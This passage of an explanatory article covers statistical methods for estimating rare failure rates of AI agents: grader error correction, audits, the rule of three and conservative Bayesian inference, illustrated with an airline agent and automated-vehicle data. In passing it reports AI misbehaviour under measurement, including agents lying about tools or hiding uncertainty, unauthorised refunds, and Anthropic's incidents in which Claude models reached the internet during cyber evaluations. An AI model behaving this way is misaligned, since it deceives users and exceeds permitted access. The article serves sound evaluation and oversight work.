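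The public data works much less well for agents. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found that errors were about 37 times larger in the six categories most closely related to agents' work, such as lying about tools, than in the rest. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations in their sample had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. Few of the conversations resemble a session in which an agent looks up a booking, changes it and issues a refund.

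Outsiders usually can't read a model's full reasoning either, and some graders rely on it to detect deception. When the OpenAI team hid the reasoning from its graders, the average error in the deception-related categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, but the difference was not statistically significant. Sheahan and Carroll found a much larger effect for concealed uncertainty, where the error roughly tripled. OpenAI could have the same problem with its private data if future models' reasoning becomes harder to read.

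Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies. For the 11 models that appeared in both tests, the ranking almost matched that of Petri, an Anthropic tool that uses invented conversations to provoke high-stakes misbehaviour. Everyday misbehaviour may be a good guide to the high-stakes kind. Or Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect everyday faults, in which case a good score on either test gives little assurance about rare disasters. The researchers don't know which is right. They also acknowledge that their judge, an OpenAI model, might favour other OpenAI models. Changing the judge barely altered the ranking, but the replacement was also an OpenAI model.

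An airline releasing its first agent has a better substitute than WildChat if it has kept customers' chats with its staff. Those chats contain its own customers' requests, although people may write differently to software.

### What past traffic leaves out

A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays. OpenAI does not expect its experiments to measure anything rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. The airline's target for wrongful deletions, one in ten million sessions, is 50 times lower. Evaluators can measure rarer failures by replaying failure-prone conversations more often and correcting the estimate for the oversampling, but they still need old conversations in which the failure could occur.

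That condition fails when a release adds new abilities. If the airline's new agent can book hotels and the old one couldn't, past conversations will contain few hotel requests and no half-finished hotel bookings. Replaying more of them would reveal almost nothing about how the agent handles a double-booked room. Customers may also trust a more capable agent with longer tasks, and attackers will try to misuse the new tool. Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence that the method works when a model's abilities change suddenly. For hotel bookings, the airline would have to rely on hazard analysis, written scenarios and adversarial tests until it had real conversations to replay.

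## Labelling failures correctly when they are rare

Replaying a million sessions produces far more replies than people can read, so evaluators usually have a language model label them. Some of the labels will be wrong, and when failures are rare, the wrong labels can easily outnumber the failures.

A grader's *detection rate* is the share of true failures that it flags. Its *false-positive rate* is the share of good sessions that it flags.

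### How an accurate grader inflates the failure rate

Suppose the airline's agent handles a million sessions and pays a refund that the fare rules forbid in 100 of them. The true failure rate is 0.01%. The grader catches 90% of these failures and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other sessions:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden refund | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No forbidden refund | 1,000 | 998,900 | 999,900 |
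| All sessions | 1,090 | 998,910 | 1,000,000 |

The apparent failure rate is 0.109%, about eleven times the true rate, and only one in twelve flagged sessions is a real failure. Yet the grader labels 99.9% of sessions correctly. A grader that never flagged anything would label 99.99% correctly, so accuracy is a poor way to choose a grader for rare failures.

False flags also make improvements harder to detect. If a new version of the agent made half as many forbidden refunds, the number of flags would fall only from 1,090 to 1,045. Chance alone can move the number of false flags by 30 or more in either direction, so the airline could easily miss the change.

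Pinterest has dealt with this problem daily for over a year. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how the company uses language models to estimate what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules. They calculate that if the true share is 0.1%, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of all flags false. They therefore write their prompts to minimise false positives, as long as the detection rate stays acceptable. They also treat a sudden rise in the estimate as suspect until experts have checked the flags that contribute most to it.

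### Correcting the count

Evaluators who know both of the grader's error rates can work back to the true failure rate. The apparent rate is made up of caught failures and false flags:

apparent rate = detection rate × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening:

true rate = (apparent rate − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

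For the airline, this is (0.109% − 0.1%) / (90% − 0.1%), or 0.01%, which is correct. But the top of the fraction is a small difference between two much larger numbers, so a tiny error in the false-positive rate ruins the result:

| Assumed false-positive rate | Estimated failures per million sessions |
|---|---|
| 0.09% | 211 |
| 0.10% | 100 |
| 0.11% | −11 |

The last estimate is negative because a false-positive rate of 0.11% would produce about 1,100 false flags, more than the grader raised in total. Some researchers replace negative estimates with zero, as *Estimating cutoff values for diagnostic tests to achieve target specificity* does for antibody surveys. Such a zero is not evidence that the agent never fails. An error in the detection rate changes the estimate much less. Assuming 80% instead of 90% gives 113 failures.

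People would have to check about 100,000 good sessions to estimate the false-positive rate with a standard error of 0.01 percentage points, which is as large as the failure rate itself. Reducing the error to a tenth of the failure rate would take about ten million sessions, ten times as many as the airline is trying to grade. Pinterest's team normally reports uncorrected figures and applies the correction once the false-positive rate reaches roughly a tenth of the apparent rate, or once the grader's bias approaches the smallest change the team needs to detect. In the airline's case, the false-positive rate is 92% of the apparent rate.

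A very low apparent failure rate gives some reassurance because it limits how high the false-positive rate can be. If a grader flags only five sessions in a million, it can't be wrongly flagging many more than that. This limit helps with the rarest categories in OpenAI's replay study, where Williams and colleagues describe their graders as "validated" but possibly "imperfect". A low rate doesn't show how many failures a grader missed.

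### What newer correction methods can do

Most recent research on correcting model-graded evaluations concerns much more common errors. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) extends the 1978 correction with a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in the grader's error rates. In one of its examples, the grader accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, and about 200 human-labelled answers are enough for an interval less than ten percentage points wide. This is useful for comparing a chatbot that answers 60% of questions correctly with one that answers 80%, but ten percentage points is 1,000 times the airline's failure rate.

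Other methods use the human labels to adjust the grader's average without dividing by an estimate of the grader's quality. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compared several methods on contests between pairs of models. The 1978 correction gave intervals too wide to be useful. The newer methods, including PPI++, gave intervals that contained the true value about as often as intended, with average widths of 27 to 30 percentage points.

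*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) restricts the grader's error rates to a range that the human labels make plausible. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods that treat all cases alike. Also grouping cases by the grader's confidence reduced the error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. The gains were largest when human labels were scarce, but they are far too small to close the airline's gap.

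A release decision often depends on whether the failure rate is below a limit, not on its exact value. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) calculate the apparent rate that the grader would report for an agent exactly at the limit, then subtract a margin for uncertainty. An agent passes only if its apparent rate is below the result. Suppose the airline's limit is 0.02% and people have checked 100,000 good sessions to estimate the false-positive rate. An agent at the limit would have an apparent rate of about 0.118%, and the margin for 95% confidence lowers the passing threshold to about 0.101%. The airline's agent, at 0.109%, would be rejected even though its true failure rate is half the limit. Even an agent that never failed would pass only about half the time, because false flags alone would give it an apparent rate of about 0.1%. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that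 their approximations may be less precise for rare failures, and their simulations used a limit of 25%.

Any correction also needs error rates that fit the system under test. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large grade Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3 on biology questions. The gap between Mistral's detection rate and its false-positive rate was 38 percentage points for Qwen's answers but only 9 for Gemma's. The smaller this gap, the more the correction magnifies any error. In one biology comparison, using the same error rates for both models put the wrong model ahead, with apparent confidence. If the airline switches its agent to a new model, it should therefore remeasure the grader's error rates on that model's sessions.

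### Missed failures and clean tests

False flags make an agent look worse than it is, while missed failures make it look better. At 95% confidence, *n* sessions without a failure rule out failure rates above about 3/n. But if the grader misses some failures, *n* sessions without a flag prove less. A session produces a true flag only if the agent fails and the grader notices, so the test puts a limit of 3/n on the true rate multiplied by the detection rate. Therefore:

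upper confidence bound = 3 / (n × detection rate)

If none of 10,000 sessions is flagged, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.03% with a perfect grader, 0.033% with one that catches 90% of failures, and 0.15% with one that catches 20%. If the grader can't detect the failure, the test gives no bound.

A detection rate as low as 20% is realistic. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) used generated conversations with a Singapore coffee brand to study an agent that takes food and drink orders. In a batch of 100 conversations, the automatic pass/fail check flagged none, but human review confirmed 23 distinct defects. The correction formula can't help when the apparent rate is zero, because its estimate is then zero or less whatever the detection rate is.

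The model that graded these conversations often detected the problems. In a set of 220 conversations, it wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125, and 114 of these notes concerned the shopping cart or the step where customers confirm an order. But its scoring form had only three categories (intent, brand voice and personalisation), and it recorded 113 of the 114 under brand voice. The pass/fail check did not use these scores anyway and depended only on crashes and a few fixed rules. A better grading model would therefore not have fixed the problem. An operator has to measure the detection rate of the whole process, up to the point where a failure blocks a release.

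Some of the failures were also hard to see in any single reply. In one test, a customer asked what was in the cart, then mentioned a dairy allergy and asked to confirm the order anyway. Judging the agent's response requires checking the allergy against what was in the cart. Zhang and colleagues included an unusually large number of such conversations, so the check would probably have caught a larger share of defects in ordinary use. They studied only one agent, and only one analyst reviewed the batch of 100.

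### Reviewing every flag

The airline can avoid most of the trouble with false positives by having people review all 1,090 flags. They would confirm 90 failures, and dividing by the 90% detection rate gives a total of 100, without using the false-positive rate. At three minutes per session, the review takes about 55 hours, compared with 50,000 hours for reading all one million sessions.

The reviewers don't have to be perfect. If they recognise 95% of the true failures and wrongly confirm 1% of the false flags, they will confirm about 96 sessions instead of 90. The same 1% error rate would produce about 10,000 false positives if they read every session.

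Review can change a result substantially. *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) used text patterns to search for risky combinations of agent skills, which are add-ons that give an agent new abilities. An audit of 200 cases found that only about 18% of the flags were valid. Two language models had first labelled these cases, and human reviewers upheld all 159 labels on which the models agreed, so human judgment affected only the other 41. An operator could save time by sending people mainly the disagreements. But even with no errors in 159 agreements, up to about 2% of such labels could be wrong, and two similar models may make the same mistakes, so people should still check some of the cases where the models agree.

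A single human review isn't a perfect standard either. Dobi and colleagues compared graders with expert labels in two policy areas, using F1, a score that penalises both missed violations and false flags. A majority vote among three professional reviewers scored 3.4 and 2.7 percentage points higher than one reviewer in the two areas, respectively. A majority vote among three language-model calls came within 1.8 and 0.6 points of the single reviewer. Using three human reviewers triples the cost, so an operator may want to do so only for severe or disputed cases.

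### Auditing sessions that nobody flagged

Reviewing flagged sessions can't reveal the ten forbidden refunds that the grader missed. People have to read unflagged sessions carefully to find those. In the coffee-brand study, two people independently reviewed 80 conversations. One found defects in 15 and the other in nine, and eight conversations were on both lists. They disagreed about another eight, and in seven of those, one of them had missed a real defect.

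A simple random audit takes a lot of reading because the missed failures are so rare. If the airline's staff read 5,000 of the 998,910 unflagged sessions, they would have only a 5% chance of finding any of the ten missed failures. If they found none, there could still be about 600 missed failures, over six times as many as the grader caught.

The airline can do much better by dividing the sessions into groups. Suppose its records show that the agent used the refund tool in 20,000 of the unflagged sessions. All ten missed refunds must be among them, so reading a random 5,000 of these gives a 94% chance of finding at least one. If the staff find three, the estimate for the whole group is 12 missed failures. Adding the 90 confirmed flags gives a total of 102 failures and a detection rate of about 88%, though both figures are rough because there are so few cases.

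*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) explains that staff must choose sessions at random within each group and weight each group's result by its size. If they read only the sessions that look most suspicious, they may find more failures but can't use that count to estimate the total across all sessions. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) finds that sampling groups at different rates saves the most work when the grader is reliable in some groups and poor in others, especially if the reliable groups are large.

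An audit also has to draw on all the relevant sessions, because even a careful one can't find failures in sessions it leaves out. Anthropic found the three incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations by searching about 141,000 transcripts. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that this search had left out a separate batch of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic came across the batch in August while preparing material for an outside evaluator.

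### Checking records and planting failures

For some failures, the airline can use a program to compare every payment with the amount due under the fare rules, instead of having a grader interpret the conversation. Evaluators of coding models similarly run the code, as in the tests on function bodies in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026).

Someone has to write and maintain these checks, including exceptions such as manager-approved refunds. A mistake in a rule can mislabel every session that rule covers. The payment records also won't show that the agent promised a refund and never paid it, or why a conversation went wrong. Zhang and colleagues suggest giving the grader access to the state of the order before and after each step, but they have not tested this.

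Evaluators can measure the detection rate without waiting for real failures by planting some. They might alter 20 good sessions so that the agent pays a forbidden refund, mix them with other sessions and count how many the grader flags. If it flags 18, the estimate is 90%, but at 95% confidence the true detection rate could be as low as 72%. If it flags 180 out of 200, the lower limit is about 86%. A cautious evaluator would use the lower limit when calculating the bound for a clean test. Planted failures take work to write and are often more obvious than real ones, so evaluators should include real failures from past complaints where they can.

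Anthropic's wider search for incidents included a small test of this kind. The company scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. The first stage looked for simple signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. Anthropic reports that the search found all four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. Finding all four is encouraging, but at 95% confidence the detection rate could be as low as 47%. The rate for unknown incidents could be lower still, because Anthropic already knew what the four looked like when it ran the search.

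## What a test without failures proves

Suppose the airline replays 30,000 past sessions through its new agent, and a trustworthy grader checks them all and finds no wrong refunds. The airline can then calculate how high the failure rate would have to be to make this result implausible, but it can't conclude that the agent never pays wrong refunds.

### The rule of three

For independent sessions, the chance of n in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper confidence bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

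(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) = −2.996

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After 30,000 clean sessions, the bound is one in 10,000. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. The table shows how many clean sessions each bound requires, and how long they would take at 10,000 test sessions a day:

| Bound on the failure rate | Clean sessions | Time |
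|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 7 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 1 month |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 10 months |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 8 years |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 82 years |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 820 years |

The approximation is very close. For one in 1,000, the exact number is 2,995. *Sample size required for no failures*, part of the manual for the Python library reliability, uses this as its worked example. The airline's target for wrongful deletions was one in ten million, so a direct test would take 30 million clean sessions, or three years of the airline's real traffic.

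The 95% means that if the true failure rate is above the bound, a test like this has at most a 5% chance of finding no failures. It doesn't mean the rate has a 95% probability of being below the bound. If the airline tested 100 agents that each failed once in 10,000 sessions, about five would pass, and all of those passes would be misleading.

Good agents also often fail the test. An agent with half the permitted failure rate has only a 22% chance of passing without a failure, and one with a tenth of the permitted rate has a 74% chance. To pass 95% of the time, an agent needs a failure rate about 1/58 of the permitted rate. An airline that expects its agent's failure rate to be only slightly below the permitted rate should plan a larger test that allows some failures.

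### When the test finds one or two failures

The same reasoning works for a test with k failures. The upper bound is the failure rate at which k or fewer failures would occur only 5% of the time. For one failure, the equation is:

(1 − p)^n + n × p × (1 − p)^(n−1) = 0.05

The first term is the chance of no failures and the second is the chance of exactly one. Clopper and Pearson published this method in 1934, and statisticians call it exact because it uses the true probabilities of each count. The usual shortcut is the normal approximation, which takes the observed rate and adds 1.645 standard errors. The two give very different results for 30,000 sessions:

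| Failures | Exact bound | In 30,000 sessions | Normal approximation | Sessions required to show 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 1 in 10,000 | 0 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 1 in 6,300 | 1 in 11,300 | 47,400 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 1 in 4,800 | 1 in 6,900 | 63,000 |

With no failures, the normal approximation gives a bound of zero, which is absurd. With one failure, the agent would meet a limit of one in 10,000 under the approximation but not under the exact method. The approximation treats the count as symmetrical around its average, but a small count is lopsided because it can't fall below zero. It also calculates the standard error from the observed failures, so a test that happens to have few failures also makes the uncertainty look too small. For an agent that averages three failures per test, the approximate bound falls below the true rate about 20% of the time instead of the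 intended 5%. With 30 failures, the approximate and exact bounds differ by only about 4%.

Evaluators should check whether their software reports a one-sided or a two-sided interval. A two-sided 95% interval leaves 2.5% on each side, so after a test without failures its upper end is 3.7/n, compared with 3/n for a one-sided interval.

The retesting rules that evaluators fix in advance should also cover extending a test. Suppose the airline plans 30,000 clean sessions, sees one failure, and decides to continue to 47,400, hoping to see no more. An agent whose failure rate is exactly at the limit then has two ways to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%. Statisticians have designed tests that allow for such extensions, but they require more evidence at each stage.

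### What breaks the rule

All these bounds assume independent sessions. Suppose the airline's 30,000 sessions are 300 scenarios run 100 times each, and the agent either always handles a scenario correctly or never does. The airline then has only 300 independent results, and the bound is one in 100 instead of one in 10,000.

Failures can also cluster in time, for example when an outage or a corrupted memory spoils one session after another. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model in which a failure leads directly to another with probability λ. For rare failures, the chance of a clean test in this model is roughly e^(−(1−λ)np), which gives a bound of:

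p ≈ 3 / [n × (1 − λ)]

If λ is 0.9, failures come in runs of ten on average, and the bound after 30,000 sessions without a failure is one in 1,000. In the extreme case where λ is 1, every session in the test has the same outcome. A system that fails slightly more than once in 10,000 sessions would have a 99.99% chance of showing no failures, however long the test is.

Like the Good-Turing estimate, the rule also requires test sessions that resemble real use. Suppose 5% of the airline's real sessions involve foreign currencies, but only 300 of the 30,000 test sessions do. Those 300 clean results are consistent with a failure rate as high as 1% in foreign-currency sessions. At 5% of traffic, those failures alone would add 0.05 percentage points to the overall failure rate, five times the bound the airline thought it had established.

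Teams can also misapply the rule of three by fixing the system and rerunning the same test. Suppose an agent has 10,000 small flaws, each of which causes a failure in one session in ten million. Its total failure rate is one in 1,000, so 30,000 sessions will reveal about 30 of the flaws. The team fixes all 30 and reruns the test, which now shows no failures. The rule of three seems to give a bound of one in 10,000, but 9,970 flaws remain and the true rate has hardly changed. The rerun shows only that the fixes work on those sessions. To get a valid bound, the airline needs sessions that nobody has used to improve the agent.

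A fix can also introduce a new flaw. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a system, and that the only apparent way to gain confidence in a fix is to run the system for a long time afterwards. They also show why further debugging helps less and less. As engineers debugged one command-and-control system, total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, but the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Flaws that cause frequent failures show up first, so the remaining flaws take longest to find. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

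### Why testing alone can't show very high reliability

In the early 1990s, two papers used this kind of arithmetic to argue that testing could not show that software met aviation's one-in-a-billion target. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, its mean time to failure would be about ten billion hours, so engineers testing one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies, they would still wait 114 years.

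Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, then considered ways around this, such as extrapolating from the progress of debugging. In an earlier experiment, removing six bugs from a program cut its failure probability per input from 98% to 0.08%. If that trend continued perfectly, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. But finding the last of these bugs would take about 340,000 years, because by then it would hardly ever cause a failure. Even the most favourable of the six programs in the experiment would have needed 45,000 years.

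Developers can also have separate teams write several versions of the software and take a majority vote on their outputs. If two versions each failed once in 10,000 uses, and did so independently, they would fail together once in 100 million. Experiments have shown that such versions fail together much more often than they would if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that defeats one version is more likely to defeat the next. Engineers would therefore have to measure how often the versions fail together, which takes as much testing as measuring any other rare failure.

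Butler and Finelli found an exception. If a system receives only one input a day, and testing each input takes a tenth of a second, engineers could expect to reach the target region in about 16 months. That was little help for a flight-control system that handles ten inputs a second. It is more relevant to an agent, because an airline can run thousands of simulated sessions at once. But Butler and Finelli warned that checking whether an output is correct often takes longer than producing it, and the same is true of an agent's work.

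Littlewood and Strigini asked what a clean test implies about the future. Suppose an assessor starts with no opinion about the failure rate, which they represent with a standard "ignorance" prior. After a system has run for time t₀ without a failure, the chance that it will run for a further time t without one is:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of surviving another 1,000. After 30,000 sessions without a failure, the airline's agent would have an even chance of getting through the next 30,000, but only a 0.3% chance of getting through a year of ten million. An assessor would need to have seen a billion hours without failure to expect an even chance of a billion more.

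A good development process adds less confidence than one might hope. If a company's method has produced a sufficiently reliable system in all n attempts, and the assessor again starts without an opinion, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten attempts, that chance is 92%, so the next system still has an 8% chance of not being reliable enough. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that combining a good process record with a long test without failures increases confidence, but not by the several orders of magnitude required.

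Littlewood and Strigini's argument concerns what anyone can show before release, not whether very reliable systems are possible. US telephone switches with complex software reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year for a long time, but people learned this from years of operation. The argument also did not set a fixed limit on what can be shown, although others have often cited one. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) explains that the limit depends on the system, the evidence and the budget. By then, cheap computing had made much larger simulated tests feasible, which shifted the doubt to whether the simulation and the program that checks the results could be trusted. The paper also says that when the evidence falls short, society can keep the system out of use, deploy it with limited confidence, or openly accept a less demanding target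 at first.

### 275 million miles and what fleets have driven since

The best-known calculation of this kind concerns automated driving. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, started from the US death rate in 2013, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that automated vehicles are at least as safe, a fleet would have to drive:

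n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years. That was the most favourable case. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, the fleet would have to cover about 8.8 billion miles and have about 96 deaths, which would take those cars 400 years. Injuries are much easier to study because they are more common. At 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the rule of three gives only about four million injury-free miles.

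Google's self-driving cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by then. In September 2026 the project's successor, Waymo, reported 271 million driverless miles, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). Waymo counted 841 fewer injury crashes than it would expect from human drivers. An 82% reduction implies about 185 crashes instead of the expected 1,026. With about 185 crashes, evaluators can measure the crash rate directly, to within about 14%.

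An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found that, over about 50 million driverless miles in four cities, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes (ConsumerAffairs, *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*). The reduction ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin, where the sample was small, the crash rate was 4% higher than for humans. The institute could not make the same comparison for other companies because they don't have to disclose their driverless mileage.

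Crashes that cause serious injury or death are rarer, but even a few can be informative when human drivers would have had many more. An earlier update from Waymo reported 47 fewer of these crashes, a 94% reduction, which implies about three instead of 50. At 95% confidence, the exact upper bound on the expected number of crashes is 7.75, so the true reduction is at least 84%, assuming the human benchmark is right.

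A single city can still provide too few miles to compare rates of serious crashes. Waymo reported in June 2026 that it had driven 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, enough to establish a lower rate of injury crashes than human drivers have there. Human drivers would have had about 1.2 serious crashes over the same distance, with a 30% chance of having none, so even if Waymo had none, that would prove little.

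Deaths are still too rare to settle the question that Kalra and Paddock posed. At the average US rate, 271 million miles would involve about three. Even with no deaths, the upper bound would be 1.11 per 100 million miles, just above the human rate, and there has been at least one. In September 2025 a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car struck them, according to tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. Counting this death as a failure raises the bound to at least 1.75. Counting only deaths that the Waymo car caused would exclude it, but then the human rate should also exclude deaths that the driver did not cause. The comparison is rough in any case, because the RAND figure covers all US roads, while Waymo's cars stay on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

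The mileage also comes from many versions of the software. Koopman (2025) warned in a mailing-list post, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, that earlier experience may be invalidated by any change in where the cars drive and by every software update, possibly every week. On the strictest view, the count restarts at zero with each version. Waymo's total grew by about 51 million miles between its figure for March 2026 and the one it published in September. Even if a single version had driven all those miles, it would have covered less than a fifth of the RAND distance.

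An evaluator needs a way to decide how much weight to give evidence collected before an update. If the update changes only how the car displays its route, resetting the count to zero seems too strict. Keeping the whole count seems too generous, though, when the update replaces the model that recognises pedestrians.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Bayesian inference starts with a *prior*, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates before the test. The evaluator then uses the test results to shift probability towards the failure rates that best explain those results. But a complete prior assigns a probability to every range of failure rates, and nobody has evidence that detailed. When failures are rare, the assumptions the evaluator invents to fill the gaps can determine the conclusion.

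Conservative Bayesian inference lets evaluators avoid inventing a full prior. They state only the beliefs they can defend, consider every prior consistent with those beliefs, and report the result from the least favourable one. Zhao, Salako and colleagues applied this method to automated vehicles in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020).

In the simplest case, the evaluator has a single belief. They are confident to degree t, for example 50%, that the failure rate p is at most some ambitious goal e. They want to know how confident they can be, after n clean sessions, that p is at most a less demanding limit q. A determined sceptic would arrange the probabilities to make the answer as low as possible:

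- The sceptic has to put probability t somewhere between zero and e. A clean test is least likely at the top of that range, so the sceptic puts all of it at e, where the clean result supports it least.
- The sceptic can put the remaining 1 − t anywhere above e. Anything between e and q would meet the limit, so the sceptic puts nothing there. Above q, the rate that best explains a clean test is the lowest one, so the sceptic puts all of it just above q.

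Only two possible failure rates remain. An agent at e passes the test with probability (1 − e)^n, and one just above q with probability of almost (1 − q)^n. Bayes' theorem then gives:

confidence that p ≤ q is at least t(1 − e)^n / [t(1 − e)^n + (1 − t)(1 − q)^n]

Suppose the airline is 50% confident that its agent pays a wrong refund at most once in 100,000 sessions, and its limit is one in 10,000. After 30,000 clean sessions:

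- t(1 − e)^n = 0.5 × 0.741 = 0.370
- (1 − t)(1 − q)^n = 0.5 × 0.050 = 0.025
- confidence = 0.370 / (0.370 + 0.025) = 94%

Any other prior that agrees with the airline's belief would give at least 94%. This figure is a probability that the agent meets the limit, unlike the 95% in the rule of three, but it depends on a starting belief that the airline has to defend.

The formula is easier to use in terms of odds. A clean test multiplies the odds that the agent meets the limit by about e^(n(q − e)), where the first e is the mathematical constant 2.718. For 30,000 sessions, this factor is 14.9, whatever the value of t. The starting belief then determines the result:

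| Prior confidence t | Confidence after 30,000 clean sessions | Clean sessions for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 62% | 57,100 |
| 50% | 94% | 32,700 |
| 90% | 99.3% | 8,300 |

Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for deaths per mile. Their engineering goal was a car 100 times safer than human drivers. An assessor who is 90% confident that the car meets this goal needs 69 million death-free miles to be 95% confident that it is at least as safe as human drivers. An assessor who is 10% confident needs 476 million. RAND's figure of 275 million falls between the two.

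No amount of testing without failures can support a limit stricter than e with this method. The airline's only stated belief concerns a rate of one in 100,000, so the sceptic can always claim that the true rate is exactly that. To support a limit of one in a million, the airline would need a defensible belief about rates that low.

The least favourable prior also depends on the question. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, studied the chance that a system will get through a given number of future uses without failing. Suppose the airline asks this about the next 30,000 sessions. The prior from the example above gives an answer of 70%. A sceptic can lower this to 61%, the worst case, by moving the doubtful half from one in 10,000 to about one in 25,000. That rate is low enough to make the clean test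 plausible and high enough to make failures likely in the next 30,000 sessions. Zhao and colleagues warn that reusing a worst case from a different question always errs towards optimism.

### Observed failures, new versions and correlated tests

The method also works when the test finds failures, but each failure greatly reduces the confidence it can guarantee. A failure counts most heavily against the idea that the agent is almost perfect, so the sceptic's best choice is now to move probability t from e down to the lowest failure rate that the evaluator considers possible. If that rate is zero, a single failure reduces the guaranteed confidence to zero, because a perfect agent could never have failed.

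The evaluator therefore needs a second belief, a lower limit on the failure rate. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on causes that no software can remove, such as a burst tyre. If the airline is certain that its agent fails at least once in a million sessions, one failure in 30,000 sessions lowers its guaranteed confidence from 94% to 16%. To reach 95%, it would need about 76,000 sessions with no further failure, compared with 32,700 if there had been none at all. The exact classical bound requires 47,400 sessions in the same situation, so conservative inference doesn't always reduce the amount of testing needed.

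For a new software version, Zhao and colleagues add a belief about how it compares with the old one. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further miles to support the same claim. At 99% confidence it needs about 19 million, and at 80% about 170 million, which is more than the old version needed from scratch. The requirement can rise this far because the assessor has replaced a strong belief that the old version met the ambitious goal with a weaker belief that the new version is no worse. Direct evidence that the new version meets the goal would help more.

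Salako and Zhao considered assessors who doubt that test outcomes are independent. These assessors think the outcomes might be positively correlated, so that even an unreliable system could have long runs of successes. As tests without failures accumulate, the guaranteed confidence rises at first but eventually falls towards zero.

A simplified version of the airline's example shows why. Suppose the airline sees a 50% chance that its agent fails once in 100,000 sessions, and a 45% chance that it fails once in 10,000 and the test can reveal this. The other 5% is the chance that the agent fails once in 10,000 sessions but the test is very unlikely to reveal it, perhaps because the test sessions are all alike.

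| Clean sessions | Confidence that the agent meets the limit |
|---|---|
| 30,000 | 84% |
| 45,000 | 85% |
| 100,000 | 79% |
| 300,000 | 33% |

Even the good agent should have failed about three times in 300,000 sessions, so a perfect record is more likely if something is wrong with the test. The fall depends on the pessimistic assumption that the good agent is no better than its goal. Salako and Zhao's preliminary results suggest that the problem is much smaller if the assessor can justify some probability that the software has no faults, but that is hard to do for a language model. A more practical response for the airline is to plant some failures in the test and confirm that the test detects them, which would reduce the 5%.

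In a second paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) account for both correlated tests and observed failures. They find that a record without failures can give less confidence than a record with a few. They also find that an assessor who begins with too little confidence gains nothing from a long test, because favourable results eventually lower that confidence further.

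### Where the starting confidence comes from

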